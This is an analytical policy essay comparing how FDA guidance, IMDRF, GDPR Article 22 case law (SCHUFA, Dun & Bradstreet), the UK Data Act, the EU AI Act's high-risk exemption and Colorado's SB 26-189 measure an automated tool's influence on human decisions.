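A model can also have more influence over one kind of error than another. In the trial, the dangerous error is to call a high-risk person low-risk. The opposite error keeps someone in hospital overnight unnecessarily. The company could let doctors keep in for observation anyone the model rates low-risk, but not let them send home anyone it rates high-risk. The model would then have less influence over the dangerous error and as much as before over the other. This change might save a life, but a single rating of "high" or "low" influence can't reflect it.

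The FDA took these ideas from ASME V&V 40, an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. They fit naturally there because an engineer who simulates the stress on an artificial joint will probably also test real joints in a machine until they crack, and can ask how much the simulation adds to the result.

The guidance is still not final. The FDA website marked it "Not for implementation" in March 2026, and the health department's database still listed it as a draft in July. The FDA's *Newly Added Guidance Documents* includes no final version among its entries from mid-August to 1 October 2026. In July PharmaVoice reported no change in the agency's policy on drug companies' use of AI. Tala Fakhouri, a contact named on the draft who has since left for the research company Parexel, told PharmaVoice that even the fastest guidance would probably take a year. RAPS's *CDER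 plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* describes an August 2026 agenda that adds guidance on software assurance for AI in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations. Final guidance would not be binding either, since FDA guidance documents generally create no enforceable duties.

### Two ideas of influence

The IMDRF's idea of influence and the FDA's can rank the same tools in opposite orders. Suppose a doctor has no blood pressure readings except the ones a program has stored, and prescribes a drug because of them. Under N12 the program only informs, which is the lowest grade for its role. By the FDA's definition its influence is high, because there is no other evidence. Now take software that diagnoses strokes from brain scans, in a hospital where a radiologist reads every scan without seeing the software's answer. N12 gives this software the highest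 grade for its role. By the FDA's definition its influence is lower, because the radiologist's reading also bears on the diagnosis. (The FDA's draft applies to neither tool, but nothing in the definition is specific to drugs.)

The FDA's definition is closer to causal share in both cases. If the stored readings are wrong, the prescription is probably wrong too, while the radiologist has a good chance of catching the stroke software's mistake. The two ideas overlap, since N12 puts one of the skin-lesion programs in category III partly because it supplements other information, which is a point about evidence. But elsewhere the IMDRF's columns mostly reflect how closely action follows the output, and an output can determine a decision even if nobody acts on it for a month.

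The advantage of the IMDRF's approach is that a manufacturer can apply it before the first sale. The maker of the blood pressure program knows what the program is for, but can't know what other evidence each doctor will have. Drug companies are better able to know this, because a trial protocol describes how participants will be sorted and a factory keeps records of its tests. The FDA can ask for both. Rating software by the other evidence works best where somebody writes that evidence down, and doctors usually don't record their private doubts about a recommendation.

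Even with good records, the amount of other evidence is an imperfect guide to a model's influence, because some of that evidence may repeat the model's mistakes. If the company in the trial example added another model trained on the same lab values, each model would contribute less of the evidence, but both would probably misjudge many of the same people. The FDA's vial example includes an independent measurement, but the FDA's definition of influence doesn't mention independence. It should, for the same reason that the operator of an anti-drone gun needs evidence other than the software's own label.

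The rule for combining the evidence matters too. Suppose a factory runs five checks on each vial, one of them performed by an AI system, and discards any vial that fails even one. The AI system supplies only a fifth of the evidence, but whenever it wrongly fails a good vial, it alone decides that the vial is discarded. If the factory discarded a vial only after three failures, the same system with the same accuracy would almost never decide anything by itself.

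People complicate this further because seeing one piece of evidence can influence the next one they produce. Suppose the hospital changes its routine so that the radiologist sees the software's diagnosis before reading the scan. The software's intended purpose stays the same, and the file still contains two opinions. But the radiologist's opinion may now be partly copied from the software's, as the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests, and neither grid would reflect the change.

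## Credit scoring in Europe: when a score counts as the decision

A bank employee who sees an applicant's credit score may partly copy it, like the radiologist who sees the software's diagnosis first. But the credit score often comes from a different company. In 2023 the EU's highest court had to decide whether a scoring company that did not itself refuse loans was making automated decisions about borrowers.

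The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. Article 22 protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. One example in the regulation is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Otherwise, the organisation breaks the law by making the decision, even if nobody objects. Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the result. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

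Article 22 tests for both severity and causal share, but each test is yes-or-no. The effect must be significant, which is the test of severity. The word "solely" is the test of causal share and, read literally, sets the threshold at 100%. If a lender's software refuses everyone below a cut-off score, Article 22 applies. If an employee then looks at each refusal and reverses one in a hundred, Article 22 no longer applies on that reading, although an applicant's chances have barely changed. *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a commentary from the barristers' chambers Cloisters, describes the word "solely" as a long-standing concern.

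The AEPD's approach to nominal human review partly addresses this, but it covers a reviewer inside one organisation and doesn't settle what happens when one company calculates the score and another makes the decision.

### SCHUFA and the missing decision-maker

SCHUFA is a private German company that tells lenders and other businesses how creditworthy consumers are. Its score estimates how likely a person is to behave in a certain way, such as repaying a loan. To calculate it, SCHUFA places the person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes that the person will behave as others in the group have.

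A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the individual factors or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

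OQ complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) how to interpret Article 22.

Both companies could plausibly deny having made an automated decision. SCHUFA had calculated the score automatically, but the lender had refused the loan. The lender, which wasn't a party to the case, could have said that one of its employees made the decision. If it had instead admitted that the decision was automated, it might have had a duty to explain the score to OQ, but it couldn't have done so because lenders generally don't know how SCHUFA calculates scores. SCHUFA could have explained the score but would have had no duty to.

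The CJEU closed this gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, by treating the score itself as the decision. Its reasoning had three steps:

- A "decision" can be any act that affects a person significantly, and the word is broad enough to cover a calculated probability.
- Calculating the score is automated processing. It is also profiling, which means using personal data automatically to evaluate someone, and which the EU AI Act treats strictly too.
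- The score affects the person significantly, because the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to a refusal "in almost all cases".

The CJEU treated SCHUFA's calculation of the score, rather than the bank's refusal, as the decision. The calculation is fully automated, and the court used the bank's reliance on it as evidence that it had serious effects. Human involvement at the bank therefore doesn't prevent the decision from being "solely" automated, since it doesn't make SCHUFA's calculation any less automatic.

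It also means the judgment contains nothing about how bank staff work. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the ruling to mean that human involvement made no difference because the humans followed the scores for almost all credit decisions. This is a fair account of the result, but the finding the CJEU relied on covers only applicants with insufficient scores. The bank might have turned down many people with good scores for other reasons. A score can determine the outcome for one group and matter much less for another, just as the drug-trial model's influence could differ between its two kinds of error.

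### The maker of an input as the decision-maker

After SCHUFA, a company can make an automated decision about someone even if it has no power to grant or refuse them anything. Boardman and Lölfing, two lawyers at Bird & Bird, point out in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the duties under Article 22 therefore apply to the credit agency as well as the lender.

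This makes sense if the aim is to find whoever can explain and correct an error. If SCHUFA has recorded a debt that OQ never had, a conscientious bank employee could study her file without discovering the mistake. SCHUFA has the data and can correct the mistake for every lender at once.

SCHUFA's legal position now depends on how its customers use its scores. Suppose it sends the same score to two banks. One refuses nearly everyone with a low score, while the other regularly lends to such people if they have a steady income. Calculating the score counts as an automated decision when the score goes to the first bank, but probably not when it goes to the second. SCHUFA may not know how each bank uses the score. It could ask its customers to promise not to rely on it too heavily, but it would then need a way to check. The medical regulators avoided this problem by grading software on its stated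 purpose, but this ignores what users actually do.

Under the judgment, SCHUFA can continue credit scoring if one of the exceptions to the prohibition applies. The Wiesbaden court thought that only a section of German data protection law on scoring could provide one. It doubted that the section qualified, partly because the section regulates the use of a score and not its calculation. The CJEU left that question to the German court, but warned that SCHUFA would be breaching the prohibition if it had no valid legal basis.

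It is less clear whether a score counts as a decision when a bank builds its own scoring model. The CJEU's answer covers a score that a credit agency sends to a third party, and it rests partly on the lender being unable to explain that score, a problem a bank doesn't have with its own model. The argument that a score is itself a decision seems to apply inside a bank too, but the bank could reply that its score is only a step towards a decision that its employee makes.

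### What would show that a lender "draws strongly" on a score

The CJEU gave no percentage or list of factors for deciding when a score counts as the decision. Its only evidence of reliance was the Wiesbaden court's finding about refusals. That finding is close to an agreement rate, which is the share of cases in which the human decision matches the system's recommendation. A bank should be able to calculate its agreement rate from its records, but that rate can differ a lot from causal share.

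Suppose 100 applicants have low scores and the bank refuses 97 of them. If the bank would have refused 80 of the 97 without seeing a score, because they also had low incomes and large debts, the score changed the outcome for only 17 people. At another bank with the same 97 refusals, the score might have changed the outcome for nearly all of them. Both banks refuse applicants with low scores "in almost all cases", so the phrase does not distinguish between them.

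Better evidence would come from applicants near the cut-off. If a bank refuses 95% of people who score just below 500 and 30% of people who score just above it, the score probably accounts for most of the gap, since the two groups are probably similar in other ways. A court could also look for a written rule to refuse applicants below 500, or for software that prevents employees from approving such loans. A bank could give employees a random sample of files without the scores and compare their decisions with the usual ones. Few banks would volunteer for this, since a large difference would help to prove that Article 22 applies.

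A lender that wanted to escape the test would have several options, some more respectable than others:

- It could review low scorers properly and lend to those with good prospects. This reduces the score's causal share, and is presumably what the law is meant to encourage.
- It could redefine a low score. Suppose it refuses 98 of 100 applicants below 500, and 52 of 100 between 500 and 600. If it calls everything below 600 insufficient, its refusal rate for low scores falls from 98% to 75%, although every applicant gets the same answer as before.
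- It could ask low scorers for so many extra documents that most give up. The bank would record them as having withdrawn, which keeps them out of the refusals.
- It could buy scores from three agencies and use the average. No single score would then play a "determining role", to use the CJEU's phrase, even if the average settled every case.

The last option is the hardest to deal with. If the bank automatically refuses people based on the average, the bank itself is making an automated decision. But it still can't explain how the agencies arrived at their scores, and each agency can deny that anyone draws strongly on its score. The CJEU was trying to close much the same gap. A court could ask how strongly the bank draws on the scores together, but it would then have to decide whether an agency that supplied a third of the average had made a decision.

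The test still has some use. A court can disregard a bank's labels, and lawyers in Colorado and California have had to define a similar threshold. But "draws strongly" works best against a bank that openly follows one score, and the judgment gives such a bank some reason to make its reliance less visible.

### What the company has to explain

The CJEU returned to credit scoring in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, the contract would have cost her €10 a month, and her credit score was good.

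The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the SCHUFA judgment left open how much "meaningful information" people can demand. On 27 February 2025, the CJEU ruled that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The central requirement, quoted by the blog datenschutz notizen, is to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A general description like the one SCHUFA gave OQ would probably fall short. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's.

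The CJEU suggested that an explanation might be adequate if it tells the person how much different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the rough test for causal share, but it is applied to the score instead of the final decision. A customer might learn that one fewer unpaid bill would have raised her score by 40 points, but she still wouldn't know whether that would have changed the phone company's answer.

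### The UK's test of meaningful human involvement

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, and has since replaced it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling was used to reach the decision. Ministers can make regulations that specify when human involvement does or doesn't count as meaningful.

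The UK test improves on the literal reading of "solely", because an employee who merely clicks "refuse" no longer takes the decision outside the rules. But it is mainly about how the person works, while the CJEU's evidence in the SCHUFA judgment was about outcomes, and the two can lead to different results. If an employee thinks carefully about each file for 20 minutes and still refuses 98% of low scorers, their involvement looks meaningful under the UK test. By the CJEU's reasoning, the score is probably an automated decision, because refusals almost always follow low scores. If another employee approves every fifth low scorer at random to make the figures look better, the refusal rate falls to 80% and the score appears less decisive under the CJEU's reasoning. Under the UK test, that employee's involvement would not be meaningful, because nobody has reviewed anything.

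LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's local government technology office and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that human review has two roles. It helps determine whether a decision is solely automated, and is also a duty under data protection law. The two roles have very different costs. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 people a year. To stay outside the rules on automated decisions, it has to review all 10,000 cases. If it accepts that the rules apply, it has to review only the cases that people contest, perhaps 5%, or 500. Staying outside the rules would then mean paying for 20 times as many reviews, which gives the lender a strong reason to make each one quick.

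The UK has also made it easier for lenders to accept that their decisions count as automated. *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, by Erskine-Fox, a lawyer at the firm TLT, describes a shift from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system built on safeguards. The new rules apply to decisions from 5 February 2026, and the UK regulator opened a consultation on its guidance in March 2026. The Public Law Project's *written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee* objected that people would lose their existing right not to be subject to solely automated decisions, except where a decision uses "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnic origin. That is a real loss for someone who wants a person to decide from the start, but a lender that can lawfully automate has less reason to pay staff to carry out token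 reviews.

### Proposals to amend Article 22

The EU is considering a smaller change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The proposal would have reworded Article 22 as a list of cases in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, were also unconvinced. The Council's April note, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition.

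The compromise does make one of the exceptions easier to use. At present, a lender's claim that automation is "necessary" for a loan contract can be challenged because an employee could have made the decision. Under the recital in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a draft from May, the lender could automate the decision even if a human could make it, provided it offered the safeguards. This would less obviously help SCHUFA, which has no loan contract with the borrower. The draft also keeps the words "based solely on automated processing" and doesn't define how much reliance on a score is too much.

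The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, and that the European Parliament is expected to settle its own position in February. Negotiations on the final text can start only after that.

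## The EU AI Act: a list of sensitive uses with an exemption for minor roles

The SCHUFA case depended on how strongly a lender relied on a credit score. The EU AI Act gives reliance less weight. It first classifies a system by its purpose, and the system's part in a decision can then only exempt it from the high-risk tier.

### The list comes first

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the classification rules, describes two routes into that tier. The first covers AI that is itself a product requiring an outside safety assessment under existing EU law, such as many medical devices, or that serves as a safety component of such a product. The second covers the uses listed in Annex III, and only this route has an exemption for minor roles.

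Annex III is a domain list, meaning it assigns systems to a tier by listing sensitive uses in particular fields. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), it covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Only the specific uses named under each area count, so software that plans lunch menus isn't high-risk just because a school uses it.

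The test for this route has three steps:

1. The provider, usually the company that makes the system, checks whether the intended purpose includes a listed use. If it doesn't, the system isn't high-risk by this route.
2. If it does, the provider checks whether the system profiles people. A system that does is always high-risk.
3. If the system doesn't profile anyone, the provider checks whether it performs one of four kinds of minor task. If so, the provider may exempt it. Otherwise it is high-risk.

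The intended purpose depends on everything the provider tells its customers, including instructions, sales materials and technical documents, so a disclaimer alone does not exclude a use. If a chatbot's terms of service forbid its use in hiring but its website shows a recruiter using it to compare applicants, the European Commission would count hiring among its intended purposes. It would also count high-risk uses among the intended purposes of an assistant presented as suitable for almost anything, unless the provider consistently excludes them. This is stricter than the IMDRF's approach to medical software, where a milder verb in the description might lower the category.

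The list is a rough proxy for severity, which lawmakers judged in advance for each use. Software that ranks applicants for a day's work at a festival is therefore in the same tier as software that ranks applicants for a permanent job.

### How the exemption got into the Act

The Commission's 2021 proposal had the list but no exemption. Every system with a listed use would have been high-risk, whatever its part in the decision. In December 2022 the Council of the EU proposed leaving out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to the decision. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 would instead have counted a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that thought its system posed no such risk would have had to notify an authority, which could have objected within three months.

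The final Act combines the two ideas but drops the advance notification. An intermediate draft on a website of the search company Algolia already has the exemption in nearly its final form, with the same four conditions. In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organisations, including EDRi, called on lawmakers to remove the exemption, objecting that companies could decide for themselves whether the rules applied to them.

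Article 6(3) now exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". Material influence is a legal test of whether a system's output affected a decision enough to trigger duties. The wording varies by law, and Colorado has used a similar phrase.

The EU defines material influence in one of the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law. Under ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, a system has no material influence if it has no impact on "the substance, and thereby the outcome" of the decision. This threshold is far lower than the CJEU's in the SCHUFA judgment. If a score changes the outcome for 2 loan applicants in 100, the lender hardly "draws strongly" on it, but the score still affects the substance of some decisions.

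Once a system's use is on the list, only a minor role can exempt it from the tier, however little harm it could do. Although Article 6(3) refers to a significant risk of harm, and recital 53 mentions systems that don't harm people's interests "substantially", all four conditions for the exemption describe the system's role. The European Commission says there is no separate assessment of risk beyond them. The provider of the festival software therefore can't get an exemption by arguing that losing a day's work does little harm.

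### Four kinds of minor task

The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, give examples of each condition. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively. A system needs to meet only one of the four conditions to qualify for the exemption, but the Commission wants providers to read all of them narrowly.

- A narrow procedural task: the system sorts applications to schools by the level each pupil is applying for, without judging the applicants.
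- Improving the result of a completed human activity: the system refines finished work, for example by making it clearer or flagging contradictions in it, and leaves the conclusion alone.
- Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them: the system compares completed checks on benefit claims with earlier ones and shows officials where they differ.
- A preparatory task: the system gives an official who is handling a benefit claim the relevant legal provisions and perhaps the office's own guidelines.

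Under the first condition, software that handles visa applications can scan documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates and remain exempt, but it loses the exemption if it hides a document or labels one "less useful". The Commission would also exempt software that spots incomplete forms so that the office can return them. That task is procedural, but if the software wrongly marks a complete form as incomplete, the applicant could miss a deadline and lose the case without anyone having considered it.

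The second condition is that the improvement must not change anyone's rights or legal or economic position. This is hard to meet when a system flags errors, because an official who learns of an error in a finished decision will often want to change the decision. Suppose a benefits office runs an error-checker only on claims it has approved. Officials review each flag properly and withdraw 100 payments they should never have granted. Each correction may be right, but nobody who was wrongly refused gets a payment, so the choice of what to check has affected the overall result.

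The third condition allows the system the most influence. An official may replace the original decision because of the system's comparison, provided there is "proper human review". The Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review of the original evidence as well as the system's result. One click per case, as at Cigna, would not be enough. But the provider has to claim the exemption before selling the system, while the review happens later in a customer's office. A deviation from past decisions is also not necessarily a mistake, because in an office that has been too strict for years, the system might flag the one official who decides correctly.

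The fourth condition covers work that comes before the assessment. Recital 53's examples include searching, indexing and translating initial documents. Translation shows that a "preparatory" task can have a large influence on a decision. An official who examines an asylum claim and can't read the applicant's language may have no other evidence of what a statement says. If the software translates "my brother was arrested" as "my brother was a policeman", the official will assess the wrong story. The FDA's definition of influence depends on how much other evidence there is, so the translation would count as highly influential.

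Suppose the translation software makes a serious mistake in 2 of every 100 files, and officials notice none of them. Suppose also that another system recommends whether to grant each claim and is wrong in 10 of every 100, but officials catch nine of the ten errors. The translation software then causes two wrong decisions per 100 claims, and the recommender causes one. But under the wording of recital 53, the translation software could be exempt, while the recommender is high-risk.

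### Why scores and recommendations don't qualify

Under the draft guidelines, scoring or ranking the material for a decision is more than a narrow procedural task, because it involves a value judgement likely to affect the rest of the assessment. A recommendation about a specific case isn't preparatory, because in the Commission's view it "plays a decisive role" in the decision. Providing general information, such as the text of a law, can still qualify for the exemption.

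Of the five roles that software could have in the welfare office, the first, looking up a claimant's declared income, might therefore be exempt. Software in any of the other four roles is high-risk.

The word "decisive" is too strong. Some people ignore good advice from an AI system, as in the West Point experiment, and a recommendation doesn't determine a decision if nobody follows it. The Commission gives no measurements to support its claim and doesn't require providers to make any.

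A better argument for putting the line there is that a rule about the kind of output, like the IMDRF's grid, can be applied before the first sale, and authorities don't have to measure reliance in thousands of offices. But the rule also imposes the full set of duties on some systems with very little influence.

Even this rule is unclear for search tools. Recital 53 treats searching as preparatory, but nearly every search tool ranks its results. If an official reads only the first three of 40 documents, their order may well influence the decision. The Commission excludes ranking under the procedural condition, so a provider could argue that a search tool still qualifies as preparatory.

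### Human review, profiling and linked systems

Adding a human reviewer doesn't by itself lower the tier. The European Commission reasons that a reviewer doesn't change a system's purpose, so software for selecting job applicants still has that purpose even if a recruiter approves every choice. Human involvement can count only as evidence that the system's own task is minor. For example, if a recruiter has already written the interview notes and the software only tidies their wording, the recruiter's earlier work helps show that the second condition applies.

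This avoids circularity, because human oversight is one of the high-risk duties and a provider can't use it to escape them. But the approach also gives no credit for unusually good review. A hiring system stays in the same tier whether its customers have two recruiters judge each application before seeing the software's ranking or approve the ranking without reading it. The US military's standard, by contrast, does give credit for independent safeguards.

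A system that profiles people can't qualify for the exemption. Profiling includes automatic evaluations of someone's performance at work, finances, health or likely behaviour. Software that copies each applicant's years of experience from a CV into a table doesn't necessarily profile anyone, but it does if it uses the table to predict who will be a reliable employee. The Commission gives an example of a system that doesn't profile people, which customs officers use to assess goods from details such as their route and container number.

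This limit applies however little a profile affects the decision, even if nobody reads it. It also leaves little room for the exemption in fields such as hiring and credit, where most systems are built to evaluate people. A credit score is a profile, so a credit-scoring system's tier under the AI Act does not depend on how much a lender relies on the score.

Profiling creates a problem for the third condition too. Recital 53 gives the example of a system that checks whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. But the Commission treats a system as profiling if it evaluates recruiters' decisions and personal characteristics to find departures from earlier hiring patterns. The difference seems to be that the second system also considers recruiters' characteristics. Still, it is hard to see how software could compare a teacher's marks with that teacher's own habits without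 evaluating their performance at work. A cautious school would probably want a system that checks the marks without data on who gave them, though such a system couldn't do exactly what recital 53 describes.

The last limit prevents a provider from exempting a high-risk system by dividing it into several parts with minor roles. Suppose one program extracts skills from CVs, another removes duplicate applications, a third compares the skills with the job advertisement, and a fourth suggests whom to interview. The first two could be exempt on their own, but the Commission would treat all four as a single system because their joint outputs materially influence who gets an interview. It applies the same principle to AI agents that coordinate through linked actions, if those actions together serve a listed purpose.

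According to the law firm Freshfields, a component of a high-risk system can stay outside the high-risk tier only if it is genuinely separable, does strictly procedural or preparatory work and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. The IMDRF, by contrast, lets each module of medical software keep its own category.

Judging the whole system protects better against evasion, but it makes a component's tier depend on how its output is used. The extraction program is probably exempt if a recruiter reads the table of skills, but it becomes part of a high-risk system if a ranking model uses the same table. The program's provider may not know which customers use the table this way. The Act covers some of these cases by giving the provider's obligations to a customer that changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk.

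### One tier, and a provider that grades itself

A listed system is subject to either all of the high-risk duties or almost none of them. Unlike the military and medical grids, the Act has no middle tier for systems with moderate influence. Software that scores benefit claims for a careful caseworker is in the same tier as software that refuses claims by itself, though Article 22 of the GDPR might also apply to the second.

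The duties are slightly more flexible than the tier. Article 14 requires human oversight to match a system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, so the software that refuses claims by itself should have stronger oversight than the software that only scores them. Causal share can therefore affect how a provider meets this duty, but the Act doesn't specify how much more oversight a more autonomous system needs.

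Because the exemption depends on a single threshold, providers have a strong reason to classify their systems as exempt, and they make the first assessment themselves. A provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning before selling the system and register the system in an EU database. The European Commission wants the document to describe the intended purpose and the listed use, which condition for exemption applies, and why the system doesn't profile anyone. The Commission doesn't ask for evidence of how people use the system, so a provider can claim that a system has no material influence without testing whether changing its output changes the outcome.

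Authorities can ask for the document, reassess the system and order the provider to comply. They can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. These powers deter misclassification, but they depend on an authority choosing to investigate. Under the Parliament's 2023 version, the authority would have received the provider's reasons before deciding whether to investigate.

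The public will now also see less of those reasons. In 2025 the Commission proposed abolishing the registration of exempt systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, kept the requirement and called it "crucial" for public accountability. But it removed two items from the information providers must register, including a short summary of why the system isn't high-risk. A journalist will still be able to learn that a company relied on the preparatory-task condition, but not how the company justified doing so.

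A change in users' habits may also go unnoticed. Suppose officials come to rely entirely on the software that supplies legal provisions, and stop looking for any it has missed. If it regularly omits a rule that entitles carers to extra money, carers will lose out. The software would probably remain exempt, because it still supplies only general information and nobody has changed its intended purpose.

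The Commission can add or change conditions if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that other listed systems pose no significant risk. It must remove a condition if such evidence shows that this is necessary to maintain protection. Neither power will be much use unless someone studies exempt systems after their release. Providers know the most about how customers use these systems, but they have no reason to volunteer evidence against their own exemptions.

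### An unfinished guide and later deadlines

The Act required the Commission to publish final guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft appeared more than three months after that date. The Commission extended the deadline for comments on the draft from 23 June to 23 July, and had not adopted a final version when the consultation closed. The Commission has promised one by the end of 2026, according to a late-July post by Secure Privacy, a compliance company. Secure Privacy expects authorities to start from the Commission's interpretation, so a provider that departs from it will need well-reasoned documentation.

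In *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, the law firm William Fry calls the draft the rigorous guidance industry had been asking for, and notes that it came out in the same week as a delay to the rules it explains. The 2026 amendment moved the start of the high-risk rules for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the rules now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

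One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, in October 2026, and are still working on the rest.

The new date also matters for systems already on sale. A company that first sells a hiring system in November 2027 can keep selling it to private employers without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.) By 2032 recruiters might be following that system's ranking for nearly every job. Its causal share would be much larger, but the duties still wouldn't apply because its design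 would be the same.

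## Colorado and California: legal tests for how much a tool influenced a decision

Under the EU AI Act, the maker of a system decides before the first sale whether the system's role is minor. From 1 January 2027, Colorado's rules will instead depend on how much a tool's output influences decisions about people once an organisation is using it. State officials spent much of 2026 working out how much influence is enough.

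### From "substantial factor" to "materially influence"

Colorado's first AI law, SB 24-205, passed in 2024 and covered systems that made a consequential decision, such as one about a job or a loan, or were a "substantial factor" in making it. According to Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, a system only had to assist with the decision and be capable of altering it to count as a substantial factor. A credit score that an employee looked at and ignored would have qualified, because it could have changed the employee's decision.

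That law never took effect. Its replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, became law on 14 May 2026. It applies to seven fields: education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services. This is a domain list, and as in the EU it stands in for severity. Within these fields, the law covers a tool if an organisation uses it to "materially influence" a decision. That phrase has a two-part definition, and both parts must be true:

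- The output is a "non-de minimis factor" in making the decision, meaning a factor that is not too small to matter.
- The output affects the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how the organisation makes the decision.

The second part is close to the rough test for causal share, which is whether a different output would have led to a different outcome. But the last words of the second part are ambiguous. If a ranking changes the order in which a recruiter reads files and she still hires the person she would have hired anyway, the ranking has altered how she made the decision but not the result. A court could reasonably find that this meets the test or that it doesn't.

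It is also unclear whether to apply the test to each decision or to the tool's use in general. A university might award up to 95 points for grades and essays and up to 5 for an AI score, and admit everyone with at least 70. The AI score makes no difference to an applicant who has 80 points without it, or to one who has 60, but it determines the outcome for an applicant who has 67. The university has to notify applicants before it uses a covered tool, when it doesn't yet know which of them will be close to 70, so it would be sensible to notify everyone.

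"Incidental, trivial, or clerical uses" don't count as material influence. The law excludes calculators, spell-checkers and spam filters by name. It also excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review of administrative processing. This last exclusion has the same weakness as the EU's exemption for preparatory tasks. If a summary of a job application omits the applicant's six years running a team, the manager may reject her because of the omission. A summary that calls her "inexperienced" is easier to bring within the law, since it arguably does more than summarise.

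General-purpose chatbots can also be exempt. The main conditions are that nobody markets, configures or intends the chatbot for consequential decisions, and that its acceptable use policy forbids using it for them. A landlord might still paste rental applications into one and ask whom to accept. The exemption requires that the chatbot not be "intended by a person" for such decisions, so the landlord's own intention may be enough to make the exemption no longer apply.

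The Colorado law has only one tier, so every covered tool carries the same duties. An organisation that uses a covered tool must tell people so in advance. If the decision goes against someone, the organisation has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it. The person can then ask to correct inaccurate data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

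### Did the threshold rise or fall?

Lawyers have described the change as both narrowing and expanding the law. The Mondaq article says "materially influence" sets a higher bar than "substantial factor". Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, a column for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also calls the new law narrower than the old one. But the full title of Troutman Pepper Locke's *Colorado's New ADMT Act*, a law firm's podcast about the effect on financial services, includes the phrase "expanded coverage". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a law can cover more companies while applying only to tools that have more influence on decisions.

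Some of the disagreement also comes from comparing the new test with different laws. CCIA (2026), a technology industry group, called it "a significantly lower threshold", but was comparing it with California's rules, not Colorado's earlier law.

Going by the wording alone, the new test is harder to meet. It requires that an output did affect the outcome, while under the old test it was enough that the output could alter the decision. The credit score that the employee ignored would have met the old test but should fail the new one.

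In practice the difference may be small, because showing that a score could have changed a decision is easy, while showing that it did is hard. The applicant didn't see the decision being made, and the employee may not know whether the score changed it. Much therefore depends on who has to prove what. Lawmakers left that question to the state's attorney general, who may write rules with "presumptions, illustrative examples, and objective indicators".

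### Two proposed standards

On 11 August 2026, the attorney general's office asked the public to choose between two proposed standards, set out in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| An output is too small to matter if | its impact on the outcome is only trifling, trivial or incidental | it is not a substantial factor in the decision |
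| If other factors mattered more | this alone doesn't make the output too small to matter | the output may be too small to matter, if those factors were independent of it and played a significantly larger role |
| Points to consider | whether the decision-maker saw the output before deciding | whether the decision-maker analysed other, independent information |
| | whether the decision matches the output | whether the output played a significantly smaller role than that information |
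| | whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the output | whether that information fits the outcome |
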